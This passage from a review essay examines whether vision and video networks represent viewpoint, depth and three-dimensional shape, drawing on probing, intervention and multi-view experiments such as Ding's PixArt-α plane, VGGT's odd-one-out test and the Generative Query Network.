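Near the fitted cameras, the baseline is as good as the best probes, so if Ding had tested only there, the results could not have shown whether the networks contained anything beyond a few measurements of spheres and shadows. Far from the fitted cameras, the baseline's error rises to 63 degrees, while the probes on seven of the eight models have errors of about 6 to 8 degrees. Probes on the models' unprocessed inputs also fail there, with errors of 73 to 98 degrees. The networks evidently turn the picture into a form in which a simple rule for direction works much farther from the fitted cameras.

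The far cameras are new to the probes, but the vision models may have seen similar views in training, so the result concerns the form of the information, not the networks' ability to handle unfamiliar views. The baseline leaves out the shading of the spheres and the pattern of the floor, so its failure does not rule out every explanation based on visible cues. Every far test camera was also at a height that no camera used to fit the probes had from a similar direction, so Ding could not separate the effect of distance from that of height, which matters for other shapes.

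### Other shapes and real objects

Ding rendered the same views with one thing changed at a time. Near the fitted cameras, probes on PixArt-α and DINOv2 stayed accurate whatever the shape, lamp, colours or floor. Far from those cameras, changing the lamp or the colours reduced accuracy only a little, but cylinders raised the error to 68 degrees for PixArt-α and 55 for DINOv2. With cubes whose faces lined up with the pair, the error was 34 degrees for PixArt-α and 70 for DINOv2. When the cubes' orientation relative to the pair varied from scene to scene, PixArt-α's error was only 10 degrees, but DINOv2's was 32.

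Ding's explanation is that the top of a cylinder and the faces of an aligned cube reliably indicate direction for the cameras the probe was fitted on, but also change with camera height, so a probe that relies on them makes errors when the height changes. When the cubes' orientation varies from scene to scene, their faces no longer reliably indicate direction, and the probe has to use something else. If this is right, a linear probe uses whatever predicts the angle in its training pictures, which may include ordinary visible cues.

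The plane changes less than the probes' errors suggest. In PixArt-α, a plane fitted on spheres alone explains scenes with varied colours almost as well as a plane fitted on those scenes. The planes for cylinders and cubes explain only about a third of the variation, but they partly overlap with the sphere plane. The cos a and sin a directions in these planes are within 11 degrees of those for spheres.

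So far, the shared code has been found only for simple shapes. When Ding placed pairs of scanned household items in the same positions, with realistic lighting and floors, no single plane worked for all the scenes in any model. Each pair still had its own plane, which explained about a quarter of the variation. Probes fitted within one scene recovered the direction to within a few degrees near the cameras used for fitting, but failed far from those cameras. For probes fitted across scenes, the error far from the fitted cameras was about 14 degrees for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 18 to 22 for MAE, but more than 90 for PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3. Some of this error may reflect too little data, since each probe had only 33 training scenes, with two new objects in each.

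### Removing the plane and writing in a new direction

Ding also intervened on PixArt-α to test whether the rest of the network uses the plane. The first intervention erased the plane at block 6 by setting each sphere's features to their average value along the plane's two directions. Separate probes, trained on unedited features, then estimated the camera's direction from later blocks. At block 7, their error rose from about 7 degrees to 37. Erasing six other directions that together carried as much variation raised the error only to 9 degrees, even though it disturbed the network's output almost four times as much. Later blocks therefore get much of their information about direction through this plane. They must have other sources too, because by the last block the error had fallen to 13 degrees, compared with 7 in the unedited network.

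The second intervention rotated the features by 180 degrees within the plane, to the position representing the opposite side of the scene. If the network encoded the camera's direction only in this plane, probes on later blocks should have decoded the opposite direction. Instead, the angles decoded at block 7 were about 90 degrees from both the original and opposite directions, and the original direction gradually returned in later blocks.

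Ding then tried to turn the view in the generated pictures. Running a diffusion model's denoising backwards from a finished picture gives a noise pattern from which the model should reproduce that picture. The model faithfully reproduced eight of 16 pictures. For these eight, Ding ran the denoising forwards again and, at every step, set the plane in blocks 2 to 12 to the value for a view 90 or 180 degrees further round. The material of the spheres, the shadows and the texture of the floor changed, but the view turned by 2 degrees or less on average and never by more than about 7.

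In another attempt, Ding adjusted the image as it was being generated until a probe decoded the desired direction from it. The adjustments could bring the decoded direction within 10 degrees of the target, but they only changed the spheres' colour. Stronger adjustments spoiled the floor and the lighting without turning the view.

The reason seems to be that the probe takes its input from the spheres, which cover 5 per cent of the picture. The spheres received 42 per cent of the adjustment, while the floor and background, which carry most of the perspective, received far less for their area. Repainting the spheres is an easier way to change the probe's output than redrawing the whole scene from another side. Editing the plane has a similar limitation, since it changes a few features at the spheres and leaves the floor, shadows and background as evidence for the old viewpoint. The starting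 noise may add to the difficulty, because Ding derived it from the original picture, and it leads back to that picture when nothing is edited.

These results bear on Harding's proposed conditions for representation. The plane correlates with the camera's direction, and later blocks depend on it to some extent. But Ding's changes to the plane did not make the network misrepresent its viewpoint, which would mean treating a picture taken from one side as though it came from the other. It may be better to think of the plane as part of a representation of viewpoint that is spread over the whole picture.

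### Intervening on depth

Sanghavi also intervened on depth by erasing the single direction in activation space along which a linear probe reads it. At layer 8, this raised the probe's error from 0.875 to 1.60 metres, while erasing a random direction made almost no difference. As Sanghavi acknowledges, the test is partly circular, because erasing the direction a probe reads is bound to harm that probe. It does not show that the network uses depth to classify pictures. Ding's version is less circular because it measures the damage with other probes at later blocks, but it still does not measure the effect on the network's own output.

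Sanghavi's other intervention transfers depth between pictures. Let h be a patch's features in one picture, g the features of the corresponding patch in a second picture with very different depths, and w the depth direction, scaled to length 1. The patched features are

h′ = h + ((g − h) · w) w

The patch changes only the component along w and keeps everything else about the first picture. Sanghavi then measured how far the depth estimates at later layers moved towards those for the second picture. After a change at layer 8, 76 per cent of the effect remained one layer later and 18 per cent remained at layer 12, the last layer. After a change at layer 1, only 12 per cent remained one layer later.

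Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer instead of only passing it on, much as PixArt-α's later blocks recovered the camera's direction after Ding's edits. But the transferred depth could survive intact and still seem to fade, because each layer has its own probe and the next probe may read along a different direction. Comparing the probes' directions across layers would help to decide between these explanations.

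Depth here means distance from the camera, so in either case it is a property of the current view. If the network did represent depth, it would represent how far away the visible surfaces are.

### Turning the camera through the whole layout

Other researchers have had more success in turning the camera from inside a network, by editing the whole frame early in the process. Hou and Rupprecht (2026), in *Probing into Camera Control of Video Models*, did this with frozen video generators. Partway through denoising, such a model has a rough estimate of each finished frame, stored as a grid of features. Hou and Rupprecht use a separate program to estimate the depth at each grid position u, place that position in three-dimensional space, and compute where it would appear after the camera moved:

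p = depth(u) × K⁻¹u

u′ = project(K(Rp + t))

K describes the camera's lens, while R and t are the rotation and shift that the camera's movement produces. Suppose the camera moves 0.1 units to the right, and two parts of the scene both appear 0.2 units to the right of centre. If one is 2 units away and the other 4, the nearer part moves to 0.15 and the farther to 0.175. Hou and Rupprecht shift every part of the grid this way, add noise again, and let the model continue. They do this only in about the first fifth of denoising.

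Hou and Rupprecht's method works without training the video model. In one generator, it reduced the error in the camera's rotation from 2.24 to 1.71 on the measure they used, with little loss of picture quality. When they tried to make the camera circle a scene in five models, it followed the intended path only roughly. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, the models scored between 0.33 and 0.64, while videos rendered from true three-dimensional objects scored 0.88. Results were better for sideways shifts than for rotations, and better for horizontal movements than for vertical ones. When they applied the method too strongly, the video cut abruptly to another view or scene instead of moving smoothly.

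This edit differs from Ding's in several ways, including the kind of model, so the comparison is not controlled. But it fits Ding's explanation, because shifting the floor, objects and background together leaves no evidence in the picture for the old viewpoint. *DreamTour* (2026) describes a related method, also for frozen video models, which corrects the layout early in denoising and smooths the correction over neighbouring grid positions.

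Early editing makes sense if the network settles the viewpoint early, and two other studies suggest that it does. Bahmani, Skorokhodov and colleagues (2024), in *AC3D*, examined 200 videos from a large text-to-video model and found that about 84 per cent of the slow, smooth motion typical of a moving camera was present after the first tenth of denoising. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from an image generator's activations while the picture was still forming. Its answers about viewpoint improved relatively little between steps 6 and 21 of 28, while its answers about textures and clothing improved a great deal. The language model did poorly without activations or with those from a different picture, so it was not just guessing from the question.

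Bahmani and colleagues also found that the camera's position is best read from the middle of their model but best controlled from the early blocks. They ran 1,000 videos of homes through the model and trained linear probes to recover the camera's path, which worked best in blocks 13 to 21 of 32. But when they added a trained component to control the camera, feeding its signal into only the first eight blocks produced better pictures. They reason that by the middle of the network, other features already depend on the camera's position, so a new signal there would interfere with them. Ding's edits to PixArt-α may have run into the same problem.

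Adjusting a network until a decoder gives the desired answer has worked for other properties. Yamamoto and colleagues used their language model this way to give pictures a watercolour style, evening light or rain, but viewpoint was not among the eight attributes they tried. Their decoder takes in activations from the whole picture, so it might avoid the problem that Ding's probe had with the spheres. *DiffusionBrowser* (2025) reports a similar method for changing the depth and surface orientation decoded from a generator. The method fails on drastic changes, such as removing half of the depth map, possibly because the model or the decoder is too small. A quarter turn around a scene would also change most of its depth map.

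### What the decoded direction is about

The camera's direction, its path and the distance of each patch are all facts about the current view. The current-view reading predicts that these facts can be found in a network's features, and it is enough to explain the results. The other readings predict the same findings, because they add to the content of the current view instead of replacing it. Probes for the camera's position therefore support the claim that networks represent the current view, but do not show whether they represent anything more.

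Probing for another camera's direction would not help, because a fixed rotation turns the code for one direction into the code for another, as it did for the camera circling the table. The researcher could report decoding another viewpoint without learning anything new about the network.

Ding's spheres are also a weak test of whether a network represents other viewpoints, because a plain red sphere looks much the same from every side, apart from its shading. The household objects do have distinctive backs, but Ding used them to test whether probes could recover the camera's direction, not whether the features contained information about the hidden sides. Shkolnikov's hands are a slightly better test, because a joint's angle is part of the hand's three-dimensional shape and a finger may be partly hidden. However, the average errors do not separate hidden joints from visible ones.

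The video edits do not show that a network's states represented other views before the edit. Hou and Rupprecht supply the camera's movement and take the depths from a separate program. Even when they set every depth to the same value, the models followed the camera about as well, although image quality fell. The network has to fill in whatever comes into view, which requires information about what scenes usually contain. But it may use this information only after the shift, when the new view is already the current one.

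A network can also track a direction without connecting it to what lies there. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models a written account of someone turning on the spot and seeing a different object in each direction. After a final turn, the model had to name the object now in view, or answer "unknown" if the person had not yet faced that way. In the vision-language model they probed, information about which way the person was facing built up through the first 20 of 28 layers, but the model answered correctly only 49 per cent of the time, while people made no mistakes. By intervening on the parts that pass information between words, Yang and colleagues traced the errors to later layers, which collected the possible objects but often failed to match the right one to the direction. A larger, newer model that wrote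 out its reasoning before answering got 97 per cent right, so the failure is not general. The task involves no pictures, but it distinguishes knowing which way one is facing from knowing what is visible there, which a probe for camera angle cannot do.

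## Comparing a network's states across views of the same object

Ding's probes for the camera's direction worked on one picture at a time. Other experiments give a network two or more pictures of the same object from different places and compare the features. If the network represents the object and not just each picture of it, the features should have something in common. Researchers can check whether a point on the object, such as the tip of a mug's handle, has similar features in different pictures. They can also train a probe to recover the three-dimensional structure behind the pictures from all their features together.

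### Matching points between two pictures

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) did most to establish this kind of test in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*. They counted a network as aware of three dimensions if its features encode the visible surface and stay consistent from view to view. For the first requirement, they trained probes to estimate the distance and orientation of the surface at every pixel. The probes did well on DINOv2 and on the image generator Stable Diffusion, neither of which had learned from depth measurements. On CLIP, the probes' estimates reflected little beyond rules of thumb, such as that the floor at the bottom of a picture is close.

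The researchers tested the second requirement without a probe. For each point in one picture, they found the point in the other picture with the most similar features. They kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches, meaning those where the best candidate was much more similar than the second best, and counted how many landed near the right place on the object. The pictures showed the same objects in different surroundings, from directions up to 120 degrees apart. In *DINOcular*, Almukhamedov, Azirar and Blum (2026) repeated the test with a newer encoder, DINOv3. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

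| Network | Year of test | 0–30° apart | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 2024 | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| DINOv2 | 2024 | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2026 | 92.3 | 67.9 | 45.4 | 32.0 |
| DINOv3 | 2026 | 96.3 | 71.8 | 41.9 | 25.4 |

All the networks match nearby views well and distant views badly. DINOv3 was trained on about twelve times as many images as DINOv2, yet on objects it did better only when the views were less than 60 degrees apart. In indoor scenes it did better at every separation, but it matched only 15.7 per cent of points correctly in the most widely separated views.

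When El Banani and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on chairs seen from very different directions, it tended to match one leg with a different leg, or one corner of the seat with a different corner. Its features seemed to combine the kind of part with its position in the picture, as in "the chair leg on the right". That description fits a different leg when the camera moves to the other side.

A failure to match is limited evidence that a network represents only the current view, because the test requires a point to have similar features from every direction. A network could represent a handle differently in side and front views, and still represent in each case how the handle looks from elsewhere. El Banani and colleagues suggest that the networks may store separate views linked in an aspect graph, the structure that Briscoe rejected as an account of human recognition. Alternatively, they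 suggest that the networks may simply be good at modeling images.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports a similar result for linear probes on pairs of views. The probes used the frozen encoders of three vision-language models and were fitted on some objects and tested on others. On a scale corrected for chance, where 100 is perfect, they scored about 98 at telling whether an object had rotated between the views, but only 28 to 30 at estimating roughly how far and 15 to 20 at giving the exact angle. Probes fitted on random labels scored slightly below zero, so the modest scores do reflect information about the angle. But this information does not take the same simple form for every object, much as Ding found no shared plane for household items.

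### Recovering one structure from several frames

Features from different views might not match but still contain enough information to reconstruct the scene. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in frozen video models. They trained a small transformer on the features of four frames from a clip to estimate how the camera had moved and, for every visible pixel, its depth and its position in space relative to the first frame's camera.

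Two other models served as reference points. DINOv2 processed each frame separately, so only the probe could relate the frames to one another. Fast3R had learned from three-dimensional data to predict such positions, so its results indicated how well features built for the task could do. Between these two were video models such as V-JEPA, the predecessor of the encoder that Assran and colleagues built, and WAN2.1-14B, which generates video. In the table, a lower position error is better, and a camera score of 1 is perfect.

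| Model | Position error, objects | Camera score, objects | Position error, scenes | Camera score, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.558 |
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.284 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.637 |

DINOv2 estimated depth slightly better than V-JEPA on objects and clearly better on scenes, so its weakness is in relating the frames to each other. Although WAN2.1-14B had no three-dimensional training data, it came close to Fast3R on objects and beat it on scenes, which were not in Fast3R's training data. A probe half as wide made larger errors on the scenes but ranked the four models in the same order by position error.

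Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of video models to the exchange of information between frames. But the models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate this cause. The reference positions were estimates from VGGT, a reconstruction network that had processed every frame of each clip.

The researchers also measured how well features matched across views of the objects, and found that matching is a poor measure of how much structure can be recovered from the features. DINOv2 matched points better than V-JEPA did, but the probe reconstructed objects less accurately from DINOv2's features. The video generators matched points worse than their reconstructions would suggest. One reason is that researchers add noise to a video before reading a generator's features, so the same point can have different features in two frames. Another may be that video features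 include local motion, which also varies between frames. Among the video generators, though, better matching went with better reconstruction.

This removes some of the doubt that poor matching would raise about the video models, but it does not support the view that they represent an object's whole shape. The probe only has to place pixels that are visible in one of its four frames. A model could do this perfectly by representing the visible surfaces in each frame and how the camera had moved between frames, without representing anything that stays hidden.

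### Rotated or mirrored

In 1971 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of figures made of cubes. The second figure was either the first one rotated or a rotated mirror image of it, and people took longer to tell which it was when the rotation was larger. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, gave similar pairs to frozen encoders. At each layer, they averaged each picture's features over all its patches and trained a small classifier to tell rotated pairs from mirrored ones. Each of their datasets had 20,000 pairs.

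When the camera circled the figure at a constant height, every family of encoders they compared, including DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP, gave better-than-chance accuracy at some layer. Accuracy fell as they let the height vary more. When the height was unrestricted, only the largest DINOv3 model had any success, at around layer 18. Accuracy also fell in realistic scenes of fruit on a table when the camera was lower and the pieces hid one another more.

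The middle layers usually did best. Encoders trained to classify images did worse than those trained without labels, perhaps because a classifier benefits from ignoring an object's pose. Training without labels is not enough, though, because a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing parts of pictures, failed at every layer.

Mason and colleagues also turned one figure through a full circle at a constant height. At layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, but not at layer 3, the figure's features traced a smooth loop that followed the angle. The loop resembles Ding's plane for the camera's direction, but within a single object.

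Mason and colleagues argue that the task requires features that preserve pose, because a completely invariant code would discard the figure's orientation. But a code that recorded the figure's shape, including its handedness, and ignored its orientation would be enough, just as a left glove differs from a right glove however you turn them. The classifier may construct such a code itself, since it passes both pictures' features through the same small network and then compares the results. Its success therefore shows that the features contain a good deal of information about three-dimensional shape, but not that the encoder performs any rotation. Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, instead built their model around an equivariant encoder, a type of network that the next section discusses.

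### Picking the odd one out

VGGT, the network that supplied Huang and colleagues' reference positions, has come closest so far to matching human performance. It takes a set of pictures of one scene and estimates the depth in each and where the cameras were. It starts with the features of DINOv2-Large and processes them through 24 further layers, which combine information across the pictures.

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, compared VGGT with more than 300 people. Each trial showed three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and the task was to pick the odd one out. Some objects were familiar, such as chairs, and others were invented shapes. On a scale where 0 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 per cent and people scored 78.9, a difference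 that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large scored 28.5.

VGGT had no training in this task, so the researchers needed a way to get an answer from it. They used the confidence, c, that it reports for its depth estimate at each pixel. Leaving out a term that concerns smoothness, VGGT's training minimised

c × error − α log c

where α is a fixed number. For a given error, this is smallest when c = α / error. With α set to 1 for illustration, the best confidence is 10 if the network expects an error of 0.1, and only 2 if it expects an error of 0.5. Depth is easier to estimate when two pictures show the same surface, so confidence should be higher for two pictures of one object than for pictures of different objects. The researchers ran VGGT on each pair in a trial and chose the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence.

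The researchers could not use this method for DINOv2, which processes each picture separately and produces no confidence score, so they chose the picture whose features were least similar to the others'. The gap between 28.5 and 83.0 per cent therefore reflects both how the answers were obtained and what each network has learned. Three other networks trained on multiple views fell short of human accuracy, so this kind of training does not guarantee human-level performance.

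VGGT also tended to be less confident on the trials that people found harder. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by the margin between VGGT's confidence in the matching pair and its confidence in the other pairs. People were right on 63.0 per cent of trials in the group with the smallest margin and 92.5 per cent in the group with the largest, and the correlation between margin and human accuracy across the groups was 0.83.

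To compare VGGT with human reaction times, the researchers found the earliest layer from which the similarities between its features consistently gave the right answer. People took longer when this layer came later, with average times ranging from about 3.2 to 4.2 seconds. The correlation was 0.80 across groups of trials, but averaging within groups removes much of the variation between trials. After the researchers allowed for VGGT's confidence, the correlation was only 0.16. They also point out that people move their eyes between the pictures, whereas VGGT processes them in a single pass, so the match may reflect which trials are hard for any method.

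### Relating two views and anticipating one

In every one of these experiments, the network receives the other view. If x_v and x_v′ are the two pictures, the experimenter tests whether some comparison M gives the right answer:

M(f(x_v), f(x_v′))

VGGT compares the views inside the network, but it still receives both pictures as input. To anticipate the second view, the network would need to represent something about x_v′ in f(x_v), before it receives x_v′.

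Suppose one picture shows a patterned mug with its handle hidden, and another shows the same mug from the side with the handle in view. A network can identify them as the same mug by matching the part of the pattern that appears in both pictures. It could do this without having represented a handle when it had only the first picture, or even if it had represented the mug as a cylinder without a handle.

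The choice of test images makes this limit more severe. El Banani and colleagues kept their views within 120 degrees of each other so that the two pictures would share some visible surface. Correct matches can only come from that shared surface, so the test leaves out the surfaces a viewer might anticipate, which are missing from the first picture. VGGT also seems to rely on shared surface, because in its middle layers the attention from a point in one picture of an object goes mainly to the same part of the object in the other picture.

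The odd-one-out result is some evidence that VGGT relates views by their three-dimensional layout, since it succeeds on invented shapes, where names and uses cannot help. That could support a claim about the shape of surfaces, but only those the pictures show. None of the results directly shows whether a model represents how the scene would look from a third viewpoint.

### Making the features agree

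Since ordinary encoders do badly on views that are far apart, some researchers have modified them so that a point keeps the same features from every viewpoint. Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025), in *Multi-View Foundation Models*, added layers to DINOv2 that let patches in different pictures exchange information, and lightly retrained the original layers. In rooms not used for training, the average distance between the predicted and true match, normalised for picture size, fell from 0.1029 to 0.0247. The error stayed nearly constant as the angle between the views grew, but rose steadily for the other methods they tested.

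Most of this improvement does not depend on showing the network several pictures together. When Segre and colleagues retrained the original layers without adding the new ones, the error still fell to 0.0347. An encoder that sees one picture at a time can evidently learn much more consistent features than DINOv2 has. This result shows what training can achieve, but it gives little evidence of what an unmodified encoder represents.

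The simplest way for a network to make matching features equal is to give every point in every picture the same features, which makes the points indistinguishable. Segre and colleagues avoid this by penalising the distance between the true match and the match predicted from the features, so that a point must also differ from its neighbours. When Almukhamedov and colleagues trained a network only to make matching patches similar, its accuracy on views 90 to 120 degrees apart fell from 17.9 to 11.4 per cent. Training it to make each patch more similar to its match than to other patches raised accuracy to 20.0 per cent, but made the features much less useful for labelling the objects in a scene.

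Even a successful version of this training could remove something that an expectation needs. Suppose that the features of a whole picture were perfectly invariant, so that f(x_v) = f(x_v′) for any two viewpoints. Then for every movement d,

P(f(x_v), d) = P(f(x_v′), d)

where P is the function that predicts the view after the movement. Let the mug's handle point towards 180 degrees. A camera that starts at 0 degrees and moves 90 degrees round the table should see the handle at the side of the mug. A camera that starts at 90 degrees and makes the same movement should see the handle in front. But P receives the same input in both cases and must give the same answer, so it is wrong at least once.

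If a network's state is exactly the same for every view of a mug, it cannot represent in any detail how the mug would look after a given movement (expected-appearance content), because that depends on the starting viewpoint. The state could still have other-viewpoints content, such as a complete list of the mug's appearances. But it could not represent the camera's current direction, so it would also lack current-view content.

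Segre and colleagues' features are not invariant in this strong sense. They are meant to be the same for a given point on a surface wherever it appears, but the camera's position can still be inferred from how the points are arranged in the picture.

Ordinary encoders are far from invariant to viewpoint. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) tested 31 of them on 125 objects, using 162 computer-generated pictures of each object in known orientations. For each picture, it ranked the others by how similar their features were. Perfectly invariant features would give no basis for a ranking, but on average only about 8 per cent of the five top-ranked pictures showed the object turned more than 90 degrees from the right orientation. The figure was 44 per cent when the starting pictures were real photographs.

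The orientation signal in the computer-generated pictures was usually strongest about 45 per cent of the way through the network, which fits Mason and colleagues' results for the middle layers. For photographs it was usually strongest later, perhaps because lighting and background affect deeper layers less. Pictures of an object in similar orientations also look alike, so features that little more than copied the picture could do well on the computer-generated views. Such features would do worse on photographs, where Yeasmin and colleagues found that ranking quality fell by 21 to 40 per cent, depending on the encoder family. The encoders therefore keep information about viewpoint that would be necessary for forming expectations about movement, but an encoder that represented only the current view would keep it too.

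## Networks trained to predict other views

A network that receives two pictures of a mug can relate them without having predicted either one. Researchers have also built networks that receive one or a few views and must produce another. The new view may come from the state that the first picture produced, or from parts of the network that run only after someone requests it.

### The Generative Query Network

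*Neural scene representation and rendering* (Eslami, Rezende and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Generative Query Network. Its encoder turns pictures of a scene, each paired with its camera position, into one scene code. A generator then uses the code to draw the scene from a new camera position. The two parts learn together from computer-generated scenes, without labels.

For the k-th picture x_k, let w_k be the camera's position in the room (three numbers), a_k the direction it faces and b_k its tilt. The encoder computes

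v_k = (w_k, cos a_k, sin a_k, cos b_k, sin b_k)

r_k = ψ(x_k, v_k)

r = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_M

where ψ is a neural network and M is the number of pictures. The generator builds its picture on a canvas u, in L steps. If v_q is the requested viewpoint, each step is

z_l ~ N(μ(h_l), σ(h_l))

h_{l+1} = C(v_q, r, h_l, u_l, z_l)

u_{l+1} = u_l + Δ(h_{l+1})

Here h is the generator's working memory, μ, σ, C and Δ are learned functions, and z_l is a list of random numbers. Where the code allows several possibilities, the random numbers select one. A last layer turns the finished canvas into a picture.

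Suppose a camera stands at (3, 0, 1) in a room seven units square, with the origin at its centre. The camera points horizontally towards the centre, where a red sphere partly hides a blue cube. Its direction is 180 degrees, so the encoder receives the picture together with v_1 = (3, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1, 0). With only one picture, r equals r_1. The requested view is from the opposite side, v_q = (−3, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The generator has to draw the cube in front of the sphere and fill in the faces of the cube that were hidden from the first camera. In training, the researchers compared each drawing with the real picture from the requested position and adjusted both the encoder and the generator.

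The dataset contained 2 million rooms, with five pictures of each. In rooms kept out of training, the network's predicted views were mostly indistinguishable from the real pictures, even when the code describing the room had only 256 numbers. When one object hid much of the scene, repeated predictions from the same code showed whole objects in varying places and colours. In mazes, where any one picture reveals little, the network's uncertainty almost disappeared after about five pictures.

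The encoder never receives the requested position, so the same code has to work for every viewpoint. In a DeepMind summary with the same title, Eslami and Rezende (2018) say that the encoder represents a blue cube as a small set of numbers and the generator supplies the pixels for a particular viewpoint. If that is right, the code describes the cube and its location rather than how the cube looks from various places. This extends the whole-shape reading to the layout of a room.

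The codes still depended on where the cameras had been. In one version of the encoder, moving the camera by about 40 degrees changed the code as much as shuffling all the objects. In another version, which averaged its features over the whole picture, shuffling the objects changed the code more, but moving the camera still changed it considerably.

### Hypothetical head movements

The Generative Query Network takes a place as its query, whereas the network in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, 2023) can take a movement. The basic version receives one complete video frame and about 1 per cent of the patches from a frame a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Because so few patches reveal little about what things look like, the network learns to take appearance from the first frame and motion from the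 patches. The researchers can then supply patches from a motion that never happened, which they call counterfactual inputs, and the network predicts the frame that would have followed.

A second version also takes the camera wearer's head movement as input. Only about a tenth of the first-person video had reliable motion-sensor readings, so the researchers trained a separate network to estimate the readings from pairs of frames. They used its estimates to train the main network on far more video.

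To measure depth, Bear and colleagues give this version a single still picture, a small sideways head movement, and no patches from a second frame. The network produces the picture that the camera would have recorded after the movement. A motion-tracking program then finds how far each part of the picture has shifted, and

relative depth = 1 / shift

If a cup shifts by 8 pixels and a lamp by 2, the lamp is about four times as far away.

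This is close to what Seth's theory attributes to the brain, a prediction of the next input given an action. It also fits the expected-appearance reading better than the Generative Query Network does, since the output concerns what a camera would record if it moved. To shift the cup further than the lamp, the network needs some information about which is closer. Its predictions may therefore depend on depth, in line with Briscoe's view that such expectations depend on a prior grasp of shape. The procedure might suggest the reverse, because depth is derived from the predicted shift, but the researchers performed that step outside the network.

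The network works well only over intervals of less than a second, so it mostly deals with small movements that bring little into view. It also tends to produce a blurred average when several outcomes are possible. In Otworowska and colleagues' example of a fruit that may be an apple or a pear, it would predict something in between.

### Predicting a motion before answering

*Ψ-0.6* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that combines this kind of prediction with language. Ψ-0.6 (Psi-0.6) is a single network with 8 billion parameters. It treats text, pictures, camera movements, depth maps and motion maps as sequences of tokens, and can take in or produce any of them. It can produce a new view from a picture and a camera movement, or estimate the movement between two pictures. It samples from the possible outcomes instead of averaging them, and can use each result as input for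 the next step.

The MindCube test consists of questions about several pictures of a scene taken from widely separated viewpoints, such as what someone would find after turning left. Ψ-0.6 got between 49.7 and 51.3 per cent right when it answered directly, depending on whether it also received depth or camera data, and 57.7 per cent when it first estimated the camera positions. It improved because it selected the real picture that matched the turn in the question and answered from that, not from an imagined view, although it can also generate a view that none of the pictures shows.

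When asked about moving an object, Ψ-0.6 constructs a scene that no camera has recorded. One question in the FlowBench test is whether a table would block the view of a chair if someone moved the table half a metre to the right. Ψ-0.6 predicts how each part of the picture would shift, generates the picture after the move, and then answers. On 56.4 per cent of 622 trials, its predicted shifts were off by no more than 40 per cent of the true distance. The best image editor that Aw and colleagues adapted to the task was this accurate on 16.4 per cent.

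Better predictions did not lead to better answers overall. After fine-tuning, Ψ-0.6 answered 73.1 per cent of the simulated questions correctly, while an ordinary vision-language model fine-tuned on the same data answered 76.3 per cent correctly. Ψ-0.6 did better on questions about whether one object would hide another (77.5 per cent to 72.5), where a picture of the result should help most. But on pictures from real robots, it scored 50 per cent on such questions, which is chance.

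Aw and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach the network which intermediate results to compute for each question about a video. On four tests not used in this training, accuracy was on average 9 per cent higher than when the network answered from the video alone. Depth and camera movement can presumably be worked out from the video whenever they are needed, so the benefit of computing them explicitly suggests that such results were not all equally usable beforehand.

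### A code that can be turned

The encoder in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* turns a single picture of a figure made of ten cubes into a three-dimensional grid of features. Turning the figure is then a matter of moving the features around the grid. If F(c) is the list of features in cell c and R is a rotation, the turned grid F′ is

F′(Rc) = F(c)

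with some interpolation where a rotated cell falls between grid points. In training, the researchers took two pictures of the same figure, encoded each, and turned each grid to match the orientation in the other picture. A decoder then had to reproduce that other picture. They never supplied the figure's three-dimensional shape.

This is equivariance by construction, and it gives unusually direct evidence about when the far side enters the code. The turning step has no learned parameters, so it cannot contribute any knowledge of figures. The decoder can, but it receives only the turned grid, not the original picture. It could hardly draw the far side correctly unless the grid already contained that side, or enough of the near side for the decoder to infer the rest. In the first case, the grid represents the whole shape as soon as the encoder has finished. In the second, the grid would need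 to contain only the original view.

The full model decides whether two figures are the same or mirror images. A second network converts each grid into a list of directions that leads from cube to cube (up, left, back and so on). A third compares the lists and either gives an answer or triggers a quarter or half turn of one grid, after which the comparison starts again. The model was right on 96.1 per cent of trials with new figures. When the researchers trained the third network to answer without any turns, accuracy was 97.0 per cent.

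So the turn adds no information that the model lacks, but it makes the comparison easier. When the researchers cut the third network down to one layer, it scored 96.1 per cent with turns and 86.2 per cent without them. The grid mattered much more. The second network could not learn to describe the figures when given pictures instead of grids.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

Much of what changes in a new view, such as the grain of a table, is hard to predict and useless for most purposes. A network can skip these details by predicting the features that an encoder would produce from the new picture. Ghaemi and colleagues' network and the predictor that Assran and colleagues trained on robot recordings both do this.

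If the encoder and the predictor are trained together, the encoder can make the task easier by leaving out whatever the predictor gets wrong. An encoder that did not encode handles would make every view of a mug easier to predict. A low prediction error would then be no evidence that the network had predicted how the handle would look.

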